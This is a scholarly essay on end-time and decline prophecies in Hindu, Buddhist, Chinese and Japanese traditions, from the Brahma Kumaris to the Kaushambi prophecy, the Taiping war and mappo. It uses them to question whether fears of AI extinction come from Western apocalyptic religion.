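Many people distinguish Asian from Western religion by saying that Asians think of time as a circle and Westerners as a line. The best-known source for this idea is *The Myth of the Eternal Return* (1949), by the Romanian historian of religion Mircea Eliade. Eliade argued that people in ancient and traditional societies gave meaning to their lives by repeating what gods and heroes had done at the beginning of the world. For them, each new year wiped out the past and began the world again. He thought the Hebrews were among the first to find value in events that happen only once, because they saw God acting in them. In India, he saw the yugas as repetition on such a terrifying scale that people longed to escape time altogether.

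Eliade found cyclical time among the Greeks and European peasants as well as in India. On his account, most of the world's cultures, including much of the West's own past, have seen time as cyclical. Writers who cite him for a split between East and West leave out this part of his theory.

The Indian historian Romila Thapar objects to the Indian half of the contrast. In *Cyclic and Linear Time in Early India* (2002), she traces it to European scholars of the last two centuries who thought a sense of history requires time to run in a line to a final end. They looked for histories in Sanskrit, recognised only one, Kalhana's twelfth-century chronicle of Kashmir, and concluded that Indians had no interest in the past. Thapar points out that these scholars ignored chronicles from other regions. Hegel and Max Weber also held that India lacked a sense of history, according to the American Historical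 Association's report of a lecture in which Thapar attacked the idea.

Thapar (1996) argues in *Time as a Metaphor of History* that early Indians used cyclical time in cosmology and linear time in historical writing.

The Vishnu Purana, for example, contains both. Between the cosmic cycles it lists the dynasties of northern India in order, with the length of each. Ten Maurya kings rule for 137 years, which is almost exactly how long modern historians think the Maurya empire lasted. They are followed by ten Shungas for 112 years, four Kanvas for 45 and thirty Andhras for 456. The list is in the future tense, as if a sage were predicting these kings before they were born, although most had died by the time the text took its present form. Jewish apocalypses use the same device. The Book of Daniel presents the wars of Alexander the Great's successors as a prophecy made centuries earlier.

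People can expect a catastrophe without believing in linear time. A cycle of 4.32 million years is so long that time seems linear to anyone living in it. People who believe they live in the Kali age think life has been getting worse for thousands of years and will keep getting worse until a violent end. Their fears depend much more on where they think they are in the cycle than on whether time is cyclical.

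### The Brahma Kumaris

One movement with Hindu roots placed the destruction of the world sooner than Hindu traditions do. Around 1932, Lekhraj Kirpalani, a gem dealer in Sindh, a province of British India, began to have visions of terrible destruction and of a paradise to come. He was nearly 60 and a devout worshipper of Vishnu. His followers decided that God was speaking through him and called him Brahma Baba. The group became the Brahma Kumaris, or "daughters of Brahma", and most of its leaders have been women. It claims more than 800,000 students in 110 countries, according to CDAMM's *Brahma Kumaris World Spiritual University (BKWSU)*, an entry in a scholarly dictionary of apocalyptic and millenarian movements.

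The Brahma Kumaris kept the four ages but shortened the whole cycle from the Puranas' 4.32 million years to 5,000. They teach that we are at the very end of the last age, that nuclear war or natural disasters will destroy the present world, and that a golden age will follow. They also teach that every soul lives through exactly the same events in every cycle. The movement announced exact dates for the change several times. A splinter group, the Advance Party, predicted that the world would be destroyed between 2004 and 2008 and that 225,000 couples would survive to become the ancestors of a new human race.

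The Brahma Kumaris' teachings are millenarian by any reasonable definition. A member writing for About Brahma Kumaris (2014) looked up the word after seeing it in a criticism of the movement, concluded that the teachings were "definitely millenarian", and went on to defend them. Belief in an imminent end is therefore compatible with cyclical time, and these believers only had to change the length of the cycle.

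The British sociologist John Walliss describes how the movement's attitude to the outside world changed in *From world rejection to ambivalence* (1999). Members at first withdrew from society, but later took a more divided position, working within this world while still expecting it to end. Walliss developed the argument with his own research on the movement in *The Brahma Kumaris as a ‘Reflexive Tradition’ Responding to Late Modernity* (2002). The early members met fierce local opposition, partly because women were taking vows of celibacy, and later members found an international audience for courses in meditation and positive thinking.

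The teaching about the end became vaguer as the movement spread. Walliss argues that the Brahma Kumaris, like other groups whose dates had passed, had to explain to members and outsiders why nothing had happened. They have since stopped setting dates and mostly talk about "transformation" instead of "destruction". Many people who attend the courses never hear about either. In an ethnographic thesis on the movement, Ramsay (2017) found that even committed members mostly live at home with their families and lead ordinary lives.

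A defender of the cultural-origins claim could say that the Brahma Kumaris got their urgency from the West. Sindh had Christian rulers and a Muslim majority when Kirpalani began to preach, and both religions teach that history ends in judgement. The movement teaches that one God reveals himself through one man to a small group just before the end, which looks more Christian or Muslim than the Vishnu Purana does. The Brahma Kumaris consider Hinduism a corrupted form of the truth, so some Hindus would object to calling them Hindu.

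But similarity and proximity don't show that Kirpalani's teaching came from Christianity or Islam, just as they don't show that AI warnings came from Western apocalyptic religion. One of his central teachings, that every event repeats exactly in each cycle, isn't Christian or Muslim. The clearest outside influence is the atomic bomb. Kirpalani's visions began more than a decade before Hiroshima, so nuclear weapons must have entered the teaching later, as an explanation of how the destruction would happen. The account of those visions also comes from the movement itself, whose members may have remembered them differently after 1945.

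Even if Kirpalani did borrow from Christians or Muslims, his followers were mostly Hindus, and their upbringing didn't stop them from believing in an imminent end. They were never typical, though, since even if all of the movement's claimed students were Indian, they would equal less than a tenth of one percent of India's roughly one billion Hindus. Gonzalez-Reimann documents other modern movements that have announced a new Krita age, around the time Western New Age groups were expecting something similar.

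### Indian engineers and a Hindu monk on AI

Robert Geraci, whose work on Western robotics began much of this debate, went to India to see whether scientists there shared the same hopes. He spent five months in 2012 and 2013 at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore and interviewed nearly 100 scientists and engineers from universities, companies and hacker groups. Dozens of them told him that religion and science had nothing to do with each other in India, he wrote for the International Society for Science and Religion.

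Geraci saw images of gods in Indian laboratories and company offices, and many scientific institutions held a yearly festival whose name means roughly "worship of the machines". He also met people who believed that ancient Indians had invented advanced technology, an idea that earlier nationalists had used to answer British claims of superiority. Most of the scientists rejected the idea of uploading minds into machines to live forever, but Geraci noticed that younger Indians were starting to take an interest.

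The lack of enthusiasm for mind uploading that Geraci found in Bangalore fits his view that such hopes grew out of Christianity, but the evidence is weak. Many roboticists at Carnegie Mellon had never discussed mind uploading either, so the Bangalore responses may have more to do with being a working engineer than with being Hindu. Geraci warns that his interviews don't represent all Indians or all Hindus. He asked about the hope of living forever, and the answers don't show whether the same people feared extinction. The interviews also took place about a decade before ChatGPT, and even his second research stay in Bangalore, in 2018 and 2019, came before most people had talked to an AI system that could answer them sensibly.

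More recently, the Hindu monk Brahmavihari Swami took part in a session in India on 23 October 2026 on whether AI could kill humanity. He heads a large Hindu temple in Abu Dhabi and speaks internationally for BAPS, a Hindu organisation devoted to the nineteenth-century teacher Swaminarayan. Asked whether AI could kill or replace us, he said it was possible if people weren't careful (NDTV, 2026).

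He was more worried about what AI would do to people before then. He described it turning from an assistant into an agent, then an adviser, and finally a companion that replaces human relationships. He joked that men already trust Google Maps more than the wife in the next seat. His greatest fear was that AI would become a kind of god. He said that no religion has a God who answers instantly, and that a machine that does could create "phantom Gods" and give people spiritual experiences they mistake for real ones. He expected the coming conflict to be between people whom AI makes more powerful and people who submit to it.

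In NDTV's account, he mentions neither the Kali age nor Kalki. He was also answering someone else's question, a few weeks after the news had widely covered warnings from American AI companies. So his remarks are poor evidence that Hindu teaching leads people to fear extinction. But he readily accepted that extinction was possible and didn't treat it as a foreign idea. He also raised the danger of an AI god, an idea Annalee Newitz had described as Christian.

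### What remains of the absence claim

Hindus have stories in which the world ends, a divine figure destroys the wicked, or everyone on earth dies, so the cultural-origins claim can't rest on a lack of such stories. The Brahma Kumaris believed in cyclical time and expected the end soon, so believing in cyclical time doesn't prevent people from expecting this. Neither Hindu scripture nor the Bible describes permanent human extinction, so the absence of that idea doesn't distinguish Hindu scripture from the Bible.

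People who trace AI warnings to Western apocalyptic religion can still make a narrower claim about timing. The traditional Hindu calendar puts the end of the age more than 400,000 years away, while many Christians have read Revelation as a description of their own century. A Hindu who trusts that calendar has no religious reason to think the end is near, and might be slower to believe an engineer who says it could be. But the engineer's warning is about what machines may do in the next few decades, and a Hindu can find it convincing and still accept the traditional date of Kalki's arrival.

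## Decline and destruction of the world in Buddhist traditions

Buddhists agree with Hindus that the world rises and declines in immense cycles and that it is now declining. But some Buddhist prophecies put disaster only a few thousand years away, and in one of the oldest, it happens because a king would not help the poor. The scriptures differ about what will end. In one discourse people almost wipe each other out, in another the earth burns up, and in a large group of prophecies people go on living but forget everything the Buddha taught.

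### The king who gave nothing to the poor

The story of the king is in the Cakkavatti-Sihanada Sutta, or Discourse of the Lion's Roar of a Wheel-Turning Monarch. The discourse belongs to the Digha Nikaya, a collection of long discourses that Theravada Buddhists, who live mostly in Sri Lanka and Southeast Asia, regard as the Buddha's own words. In *The Dīgha Nikāya*, Bretfeld (2025) reprints Maurice Walshe's translation and dates the text to between the fifth and first centuries BCE.

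Seven good kings rule in turn over people who live for 80,000 years. The eighth governs by his own ideas without asking his retired father for guidance. When the country starts to do badly, his ministers explain a king's duties, but he takes only half their advice, setting up guards and giving nothing to the needy.

Poverty spreads, and a man steals. He tells the king that he has nothing to live on, so the king gives him some property. Other people hear about this and start stealing in the hope of getting the same. The king worries that he is encouraging theft and has the next thief beheaded. People conclude that they should get swords too and behead anyone they rob.

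From then on, each new vice shortens the lives of the next generation.

| What spread | How long their children lived |
|---|---|
| Theft, weapons and killing | 40,000 years |
| Lying | 20,000 |
| Speaking evil of others | 10,000 |
| Adultery | 5,000 |
| Harsh speech and idle chatter | 2,500 or 2,000 |
| Covetousness and hatred | 1,000 |
| False opinions | 500 |
| Incest, excessive greed and deviant practices | 250 or 200 |
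| Disrespect for parents, holy men and clan heads | 100 |

In the Buddha's day a long life lasted about a hundred years, so the rest of the story, in which lifespans shrink to ten years, is prophecy. By then girls will marry at five, butter and salt will have vanished, and nobody will have a word for "moral". Then, in a "sword-interval" of seven days, people will mistake each other for wild beasts and kill each other.

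A few people who want neither to kill nor to die will hide in jungles and mountains, living on roots and fruit. When they come out, they will be overjoyed to find one another alive. They will decide that their own bad habits caused the slaughter and begin by giving up killing. Their children will live for twenty years, and after twelve generations people will again live for 80,000 years. In that age the next Buddha, Metteyya (better known by his Sanskrit name, Maitreya), will be born and teach the same truth as the previous Buddha.

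Bretfeld describes the decline as the "near extinction of humankind" through political failure. A policy mistake by someone in power leads to poverty, poverty to theft, and theft to violence, with no god passing judgment. The AI catastrophe argument also relies on a chain of causes, though a different one.

It's less clear whether better conduct could have prevented the disaster. The king could have given to the poor, and his ministers told him to. But the Buddha describes the future part of the decline as certain, and other Theravada texts treat such declines as a regular event. Ancient Buddhist Texts' *The Chronicle of Buddha Vessabhū* describes lifespans falling to ten years and recovering long before our own age. In the discourse, conduct does affect who survives, since those who refuse to kill are the ones who live. They have no Buddhist teaching to guide them, because the old teaching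 has vanished and Maitreya hasn't yet come. Bretfeld infers that people have some basic morality even without Buddhism.

The story also circulated outside Theravada Buddhism. Two versions survive in Chinese, and Anālayo (2014) translates one of them in *Maitreya and the Wheel-turning King*.

### The sermon of the seven suns

The seven suns that burn the world in the Vishnu Purana also appear in a sermon in the Anguttara Nikaya, a Buddhist collection. In the translation in Dhamma.gift's *Seven Suns*, the Buddha tells his monks that a time will come when no rain falls for hundreds of thousands of years and every plant dies. Then, at long intervals, more suns appear. The second sun dries up the streams, the third the Ganges and the other great rivers, and the fourth the lakes that feed them. Under the fifth, the ocean shrinks until only pools the size of a cow's hoofprint remain. Under the sixth,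 the earth and Sineru, the king of mountains, smoke like a potter's kiln. Under the seventh, they burst into flame and leave neither ash nor soot.

Nobody causes this fire or can prevent it. The Buddha doesn't mention any human deaths, although people could hardly have outlived the plants. After each stage, he repeats that the world's impermanence is enough to make the monks lose their attachment to it and seek liberation.

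Some beings escape the fire in higher heavens. The Buddha tells the monks about Sunetta, a teacher of the distant past who cultivated loving-kindness for seven years and, as a result, did not return to this world for seven cycles of destruction and renewal. Each time the world dissolved, he went to a higher heaven, and when it formed again, he was reborn in an empty palace of the god Brahma. His good conduct kept him away from the fire but could not prevent it. The point of the story is that it did not free him from old age, death and suffering either.

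Western readers have noticed the resemblance to the Bible since at least 1900, when a Chicago magazine published *Buddha's Discourse on the End of the World* (Edmunds, 1900), an English translation with New Testament verses printed above it. In one of them, from the Second Letter of Peter, the heavens pass away and the elements dissolve "with fervent heat". The image of a burning world is too general to show that either tradition borrowed from the other.

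### The end of the Buddha's teaching

Buddhist prophecies about the end of the dharma predict the loss of the Buddha's teaching, as a living community remembers and practises it, rather than the end of the world. The historian Jan Nattier distinguishes the two in *Once Upon a Future Time* (1991), a detailed study of these prophecies. In Buddhist tradition, the world goes through long cycles of decline and recovery. A buddha's teaching lasts for a much shorter time within these cycles and ends when nobody remembers it. Human beings are still there afterwards, and a later buddha will discover the same truth again. When Nattier writes of the dharma's "eventual extinction" in a magazine introduction to one prophecy, she means that a religion will die out, not that humanity will.

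Buddhist texts repeatedly extended how long the Buddha's teaching was expected to last. In an encyclopedia entry, *Decline of the Dharma*, Nattier explains that the earliest texts to give a figure, from perhaps a century after the Buddha's death, predicted that it would last 500 years. According to these texts, it would have lasted 1,000 if he hadn't let women become nuns. Early in the first millennium CE, Buddhists realised that the 500 years were over, and new texts gave it 1,000. Later ones gave it 1,500, 2,000 or 2,500. Theravada Buddhists had a figure of 5,000 by the fifth century CE, and this also became standard in Tibet.

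Tilak gave a similar explanation for the great length of the Kali age, but the evidence is better for the Buddhist case because many of the texts with the successive dates survive. They also show that Buddhists sometimes put the end close to their own time. A monk who lived 450 years after the Buddha and believed the first timetable would have expected his religion to disappear within about a lifetime.

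The *Anagatavamsa*, or Chronicle of the Future, describes this disappearance in a passage translated in Bretfeld's *Anāgatavaṃsa (Deśanā)* (2025). First, nobody can reach the higher stages of the path any more. Then the last monk who keeps the basic rules breaks them or dies. Next, people forget the scriptures so completely that when a pious king sends an elephant through his city with a thousand coins for anyone who can recite one four-line verse, no one claims them. The last monks wear only a scrap of yellow cloth round their necks or ears, and eventually throw that away too. Finally, the Buddha's relics gather under the tree where he was enlightened, form an image of him, preach to the gods with no humans present, and burn up.

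The Thai calendar counts from the Buddha's death, and 2026 is its year 2569, so a 5,000-year limit leaves a little over 2,400 years:

5,000 − 2,569 = 2,431

Bretfeld notes that on this timetable the teaching disappears just as human morality reaches its lowest point. He thinks Buddhists combined stories that were originally separate, and that the timing is a coincidence within the combined story. A Theravada Buddhist who accepts this timetable should expect the seven days of killing in about 2,400 years. That is a long way off, but much sooner than the arrival of Kalki, which is more than 400,000 years away.

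Buddhists thought that the teaching had to end eventually, like everything that comes into being, but that people's conduct could hasten or slow its end. In *A Counterfeit of the True Dhamma*, an early discourse, the Buddha says that worthless people inside the religious community make the teaching disappear, not earth, water, fire or wind. In the Tibetan prophecy that Nattier translated, monks of the last period chase profit, steal from better monks and even try to seize the throne, but wherever a few people still practise properly, rain falls on time and there is less disease.

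The most dramatic version is the Kaushambi prophecy, named after an Indian kingdom, in which conflict among the monks ends the dharma (Liu 2023). Foreign kings invade India and attack Buddhists, and a Buddhist king defeats them. He invites all the monks to a great feast, where they quarrel, and rival factions murder the last enlightened monk and the last master of the scriptures. Nattier dates the prophecy to northwest India between the early second century CE and the middle of the third, when Buddhists there were prosperous. She thinks Buddhists told the story to shake their own community out of complacency. The review of her book in *The Eastern Buddhist* compares this purpose with that of the early Hebrew prophets, who also criticised their own people.

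A modern writer for Buddhistdoor uses the Buddhist prophecy about Kaushambi to warn about global war. The writer reads the story as a warning about man-made catastrophe and compares it with the Doomsday Clock, on which American scientists show how close they think humanity is to destroying itself. This reading goes beyond the original story, in which most of the population is presumably still alive after the feast.

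Chinese Buddhists added a long last period in which the teaching survives but people can barely follow it. Later movements in China and Japan acted on this idea. Nattier argues that this "final dharma" was invented in China and had no Indian original. Her reviewer agrees that the scheme of three periods isn't Indian but points out that Indian texts already linked the "latter time" with the destruction of the true dharma, and both accounts have the idea developing in Asia.

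### The war of Shambhala

The Kalachakra Tantra, or Wheel of Time, one of the most revered scriptures of Tibetan Buddhism, predicts that barbarians will threaten the Buddhist kingdom of Shambhala. The kingdom's twenty-fifth king, Raudrachakrin, will win the final war and revive Buddhism (Nishioka 2006, *The Country of Shambhala*), and a golden age will follow. Study Buddhism's *The Prophets of the Non-Indic Invaders in Kalachakra* follows a theory that Buddhists compiled the surviving version of the scripture around 900 CE, in a region stretching from eastern Afghanistan to Kashmir.

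The barbarians are almost certainly Muslims. Study Buddhism's *Holy Wars in Buddhism and Islam* explains that the text puts the founding of their religion within two years of 622, the first year of the Muslim calendar. The barbarians' customs include circumcision, veiled women and prayer five times a day towards a holy land.

Writers disagree about what the Kalachakra prophecy of a future invasion shows about Buddhism. Victor and Victoria Trimondi used it in a hostile book about the Dalai Lama. Rakow (2012), in *Kalacakra in Transition*, objects that they treat certain passages as if they were the whole scripture, though she accepts that parts of it do describe a holy war against the forces of evil. Study Buddhism's *The Kalachakra Prophesies of a Future Invasion* identifies the invaders as followers of a messianic form of Shia Islam who expected a saviour called the Mahdi. It says that the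 invaders also have a meaning within the body and another within meditation. These inner meanings don't cancel the outer one.

That identification makes Islam the source of the prophecy's enemy, but the plot appears to be older. A defender of the cultural-origins claim could argue that if this is the most apocalyptic of the Buddhist prophecies, and the people who wrote it knew Muslims who were waiting for a messiah, they may have taken the pattern from an Abrahamic religion. They may well have borrowed something. But an earlier king of Shambhala, who unites his people against the coming danger, has the title Kalki, and the Kalki of the Vishnu Purana also comes from Shambala to kill barbarians. If Taylor's guess about the date of that Purana is right, Indians were telling this story at least a century before Islam existed.

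The defenders win the war with the help of their ancestors' preparations, and human history continues afterward. Tibetans have used the prophecy to calculate that the dharma will last 5,104 years in all, so even the golden age is temporary.

### Whether rebirth makes extinction less final

None of these texts describes human extinction in the strict sense. The discourse about the eighth king comes closest, because humanity survives only through the people who hide from the killing. Their descendants are alive when Maitreya comes. The seven suns leave nobody alive on earth, but beings continue to live elsewhere and the world forms again.

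A defender of the cultural-origins claim could reasonably reply that Buddhists have stories about the end of the world but little reason to dread it as people in the West do. People who believe that the world has ended and begun again many times, and that they have lived before and will live again, may not see human extinction as a permanent loss. In the sermon of the seven suns, the Buddha tells his monks to free themselves from the world rather than save it. Nattier also finds that Buddhists don't think of history as moving towards a goal, so extinction wouldn't prevent history from reaching one.

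This reply concerns how bad extinction would be, not whether AI could cause it, and rebirth may not make it less bad. For Buddhists, repeated rebirth is the problem, which is why Sunetta's splendid series of lives counts as a failure. They also value human life as an unusually good opportunity to escape the cycle. One early discourse compares the chance of returning from the lower realms to human life with the chance that a blind turtle, surfacing once a century, will put its neck through a floating yoke. If humans died out, beings would lose that opportunity until humans appeared again. A Buddhist could reasonably consider even a temporary extinction a disaster.

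How Buddhists react to the prospect of annihilation is a separate question, and scholars writing in English were slow to ask it. Barrett (2022), in *A Sense of an Ending*, recalls that in the 1970s, when many people had already confronted the possibility of nuclear war, English-language scholars of Asia seemed unaware that reactions there might differ from Jewish and Christian ones. The defender could be right that they do differ, but the sermon of the seven suns can't show it, because its audience was monks and few lay people have arranged their lives around its prediction that the ocean will dry up.

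Belief in an inevitable end does not always make people passive. Buddhists run hospitals even though they know that every patient will eventually die. When Sri Lankan Buddhists accepted that the dharma would be gone within 5,000 years, they worked hard to preserve the written scriptures. Nattier finds the same "fierce conservatism" in much of South and Southeast Asia, where Buddhists tried to keep the original teaching intact for as long as they could.

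## End-time movements in China, Japan and Korea

The seven suns are unimaginably far in the future, but many people in East Asia have expected the present age to end within their lifetimes, and some left home, rebelled or killed because of this belief.

These movements can test the claim that Asian religious cultures lack Western-style end-time belief, as long as the believers didn't get the idea from Christians. The first known Christian missionary in China reached the capital in 635. Jesuits began preaching in Japan in 1549, and Koreans founded their first Catholic community in 1784.

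### The Yellow Turbans and Li Hong

In the years before 184 CE, a healer called Zhang Jue gathered several hundred thousand followers in eastern China. He had the sick confess their sins and gave them charmed water to drink. His movement, the Way of Highest Peace, announced that the "blue heaven" was dead and that a yellow heaven would replace it in 184, the first year of a new sixty-year cycle in the Chinese calendar. The blue heaven probably meant the ruling Han dynasty. Followers chalked the name of that year on the gates of government offices. An informer revealed their plans, so they rebelled earlier than intended, wearing yellow headscarves. The army defeated their main force within a year.

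In *Millenarianism*, Shek (2005) calls this the first large religious rebellion in Chinese history. Some scholars trace its militancy to the *Taiping jing*, or Classic of Highest Peace, a Daoist book in which heavenly agents are about to renew the world. But historians know Zhang's followers mainly from chronicles written by their enemies, so it's hard to tell whether the rebels expected a new universe or only a new dynasty.

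The Divine Incantations, a Daoist scripture from the early fifth century, is much more explicit. In Shek's summary, accumulated evil has thrown the cosmos into crisis, and floods thousands of feet high and epidemics of every kind are about to strike. A saviour called Li Hong, a form of the deified sage Laozi, will rescue his believers and destroy everyone else. Afterwards, one sowing will yield nine harvests, people will live for 3,000 years, and everybody will be a sage.

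The scripture gave the year of the disaster by its name in the sixty-year cycle, and readers generally took it to mean 392. That year had already passed when the compilers finished, but the name recurs every sixty years, so a disappointed believer could look ahead to 452. During the fourth and fifth centuries, many rebel leaders claimed to be Li Hong.

Shek calls the perfect world in such prophecies a "New Jerusalem", a phrase from Revelation. Using Christian terms for a Daoist book can exaggerate its likeness to Christian prophecy, but the likeness here doesn't depend on the terms, since the book itself has a date, a saviour, a saved group and a better world to come.

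### Prince Moonlight

Chinese Buddhists had to depart further from their scriptures to expect a saviour soon. In the canon, Maitreya, the next Buddha, arrives in a time of peace and prosperity. Hughes finds in *Waiting for Darkness* (2014) that some Chinese scriptures outside the canon moved his arrival to a time of chaos and destruction. According to Shek, the belief that he would come soon was widespread from the fifth century.

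Prince Moonlight went through a similar change. In the original Indian story, he is a boy who tries to stop his father from harming the Buddha, and there is no mention of the end of the world. *State-Sponsored Maitreya Cult and the Shouluo Biqiu Jing* (Campa, 2024) describes how a later version added a prophecy that he would become a Buddha in China. In 365 a Chinese scholar wrote to a famous monk that Moonlight was going to appear. Another scripture, now lost, foretold that the prince would arrive with a great flood in a particular year.

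Only one surviving scripture has Prince Moonlight as its main character. In it, a monk called Shouluo meets 500 immortals on a pilgrimage to see the prince, who is waiting for the end of the age in a cave on Penglai, an island of immortals in Chinese legend. A king who has joined the pilgrims asks about the future. Moonlight at first refuses to answer, then describes the coming disasters and how to avoid them. According to Campa, Zürcher's *Prince Moonlight* (2013; first published in 1982) dates the scripture to between 518 and 589 and connects it with religious revolts.

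The most violent of these revolts began in 515, when a preacher named Faqing told his followers that killing one man would make them first-stage bodhisattvas (beings on the way to becoming Buddhas) and that killing ten would raise them to the tenth stage. They killed monks and nuns and burned scriptures under the slogan "a new Buddha appeared; he will eradicate the old demons". Campa connects the slogan with Maitreya, and the attacks on monks with a scripture in which demons disguise themselves as monks in the last days. The story comes from an official history, whose compilers may have exaggerated the claim that followers earned rank by murder. But the sect's remaining members were committed enough to rebel again in 517, after the army had crushed the first revolt.

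### The White Lotus and the three ages

The name White Lotus once belonged to respectable groups of lay Buddhists, but later Chinese officials used it for many banned sects, most of which had names of their own. In the 1350s the sect leader Han Shantong proclaimed the coming of Maitreya and of a "Prince of Light". The government executed him, but the rebellion he inspired helped bring down China's Mongol dynasty.

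Shek thinks that the Prince of Light came from Manichaeism, a Persian religion in which light and darkness fight each other. If he is right, this case has some Christian influence, because Mani, who founded the religion in the third century, grew up in a Jewish-Christian sect and called himself an apostle of Jesus. His followers brought it to China in the seventh century. But the Great Immortal already calls Prince Moonlight the "King of Light" in the scripture about the monk Shouluo, which Zürcher dates to before Manichaeans reached China. Han may therefore have taken the title from Chinese Buddhists.

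Later sectarians divided time into three ages, each with its own Buddha. They believed the third age, Maitreya's, was about to begin. Floods, epidemics and earthquakes would tear the cosmos apart and separate the saved from the doomed. Maitreya would then bring the survivors home to the Eternal Mother, the ancestor of the human race, who had promised to save all her repentant children.

Patheos' *The Third Age Dawns in China* finds the first trace of this scheme in a sectarian scripture of 1430 and says that scholars have struggled to explain where it came from. Shek points to the three stages of history in Manichaeism. A Christian source is also possible, because Joachim of Fiore, an Italian abbot who died in 1202, taught that a third age was coming, and Franciscan friars preached in Beijing from the 1290s. But this doesn't show that the Chinese scheme was borrowed from Christianity.

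The authorities mostly ignored scriptures of this kind until the early seventeenth century. In 1622 the Ming dynasty faced its largest millenarian rebellion, which Patheos traces to the sect leader Wang Sen. Shek stresses that the link between such beliefs and revolt was never direct, and thousands of people must have waited for the Eternal Mother without picking up a weapon.

### Confucian cycles and the end of humanity

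Confucius and his followers looked for perfection in the distant past, under sage kings such as Yao and Shun. They explained political change as a cycle in which dynasties fall but the world continues. Heaven gives a virtuous family a mandate to rule, its later rulers become corrupt, floods and famines show that Heaven is displeased, and another family takes over. The philosopher Mencius thought that a true king should appear about every 500 years.

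Shao Yong (1012–1077), a Confucian thinker, worked out a much larger cycle. He modelled it on the calendar, which had twelve months in a year, thirty days in a month and twelve hours in a day. Each "hour" of his cosmic year lasted thirty human years.

12 × 30 × 12 × 30 = 129,600 years

In the first cosmic month heaven forms, in the second the earth, and in the third living things. Civilisation is at its best in the sixth month, under Yao. Living things disappear in the eleventh, about 44,000 years from now by the usual dating. After the twelfth month everything starts again.

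A student once asked Zhu Xi whether heaven and earth could be destroyed. Zhu, who died in 1200 and whose commentaries later became the basis of China's civil service examinations, answered that they couldn't. But he said that when people had completely lost the Way, everything would dissolve into chaos, all humans and other things would perish, and the world would begin again.

Zhu Xi, one of the most influential Confucians in history, taught that humanity would die out, at least for a time, because of its own conduct. This seriously undermines the claim that Confucian culture has no such idea. But he didn't say that it would happen soon, and no movement formed to prepare for it.

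### Why officials treated prophecy as sedition

In China, a preacher who predicted the end of the age was also predicting the end of the dynasty. Under the theory of Heaven's mandate, floods and epidemics showed that Heaven had abandoned the emperor, so prophesying them amounted to a call to rebel. Shek adds that sect members treated each other as brothers and sisters, which weakened the family ties that Confucians valued most, and that men and women mixed on fairly equal terms. Groups that used the same scriptures could also form regional networks quickly.

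Tang dynasty law made writing such prophecies punishable by strangulation. The Ming code named the Maitreya and White Lotus societies and set the same penalty for their leaders. The founder of the Ming dynasty knew how dangerous these societies could be, since he had risen to power in the rebellion that Han Shantong's sect began.

Some emperors promoted prophecies about themselves. In 583 the first Sui emperor had a Kashmiri monk add a passage to a Buddhist scripture, predicting that Prince Moonlight would be reborn as a king of "Great Sui". Empress Wu Zetian, who took the throne in 690, probably commissioned a passage in which Moonlight returns as a female ruler. *Worldly Saviors and Imperial Authority in Medieval Chinese Buddhism*, a Reading Religion review of a later book by Hughes, describes how the Sui emperor and his advisers also turned the saviour from a bringer of peace into a warrior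 who unifies the empire by force.

Christian rulers in Europe, like Confucian officials in China, were hostile to end-time movements. In 1535 the Bishop of Münster's army retook the city from Anabaptists, radical Protestants who had declared it the New Jerusalem, and the bishop had their leaders tortured to death.

In December 2012, Chinese police detained about a thousand people, many of them from a sect called the Church of Almighty God, for spreading a rumour that the world was about to end. Because talking about the end of the world can lead to arrest in China, the lack of public talk about it there today is weak evidence that nobody believes in it.

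### The Taiping war

The Taiping movement is the largest Chinese end-time movement and the hardest to classify. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, had repeatedly failed the civil service examinations. In 1837 he had a series of dreams in which he visited heaven and met the one true God, and he later decided that he was God's second son and the younger brother of Jesus. His followers' war against the Qing dynasty from 1850 to 1864 killed between 20 and 40 million people, according to Bohr and Hamm's *Taiping 太平 Movement*.

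Hong already owned a Christian tract by a Chinese convert when he had the dreams, though he seems not to have read it closely until 1843. When his army captured Nanjing in 1853, he made it his capital and saw it as the New Jerusalem of Revelation. He also had Chinese sources. He named his state the Heavenly Kingdom of Highest Peace. "Highest peace", or *taiping*, had been the ideal of the Yellow Turbans nearly 1,700 years earlier. *Religious Nationalism, Violence, and Taiping Christianity*, a study of the movement's theology, describes how the movement gradually broke with Confucianism, until only one of Hong's kings wanted to keep the classics.

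Historians have disagreed for decades about how much Christianity mattered to the Taiping movement. Some consider it a superficial addition to a Chinese rebellion, while others give it a larger part in the movement's beliefs. The disagreement hardly matters for testing the cultural-origins claim. The movement's leader, Hong Xiuquan, had read Christian books, so his case isn't evidence that Chinese people arrive at such beliefs without them.

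### Japan's final age

Chinese and Japanese Buddhists divided the time after the Buddha's death into three ages, those of the true, the counterfeit and the final dharma. In the final age, *mappo* in Japanese, the teaching survives but hardly anyone can reach enlightenment through it. In *Seeking Enlightenment in the Last Age*, Stone (2023) traces the sequence to a scripture whose warnings may reflect King Mihirakula's brutal invasion of Buddhist lands in the sixth century.

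East Asian Buddhists generally believed that the Buddha had died in 949 BCE. Many Japanese allowed a thousand years for each of the first two ages, which gives a starting date for the third (the extra 1 again allows for the missing year zero):

2,000 − 949 + 1 = 1052 CE

That year the regent Fujiwara no Yorimichi turned his villa at Uji, near Kyoto, into a temple, and soon added a hall for Amida, the Buddha who welcomes believers to a paradise called the Pure Land. Other aristocrats buried copies of scriptures to preserve them until Maitreya's arrival.

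Most Japanese people in the thirteenth century believed that the last and worst age of Buddhism had begun and that ordinary religious practice might no longer work, and they saw a run of natural disasters as confirmation, according to Collinson, Plant and Wilkinson in *Nichiren (1222–1282 CE)*. This age was supposed to last 10,000 years, so few Japanese thought the world was about to end.

Two reformers drew very different lessons from the belief in a final age. Honen, who founded Pure Land Buddhism as a separate school in Japan, thought that people in this age were too weak for difficult practices and should simply call on Amida's name. Nichiren thought the Buddha had intended the Lotus Sutra, his favourite scripture, for exactly this age. 500 Yojanas' *Being a Leper Who Chants Namu-Myōhō-Renge-Kyō* explains that he therefore saw it as the time when chanting the sutra's title was destined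 to spread.

In 1260 Nichiren sent the government a treatise warning that Japan would suffer rebellion and foreign invasion if it went on supporting false teachings, mainly Honen's. The authorities exiled him. Mongol fleets attacked in 1274 and 1281, which his followers took as proof that he had been right. He predicted a national disaster rather than human extinction, but like Jonah he warned of something people could still prevent.

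Stone writes that Dogen, who founded the Soto school of Zen in Japan, dismissed the three ages as a provisional teaching. Meulen (1997) treats *mappo* as more rhetoric than history. Preachers had a motive to emphasize the decline, since each claimed to offer the one practice that still worked, but their rhetoric could persuade only people who found it believable.

### Omoto and Aum Shinrikyo

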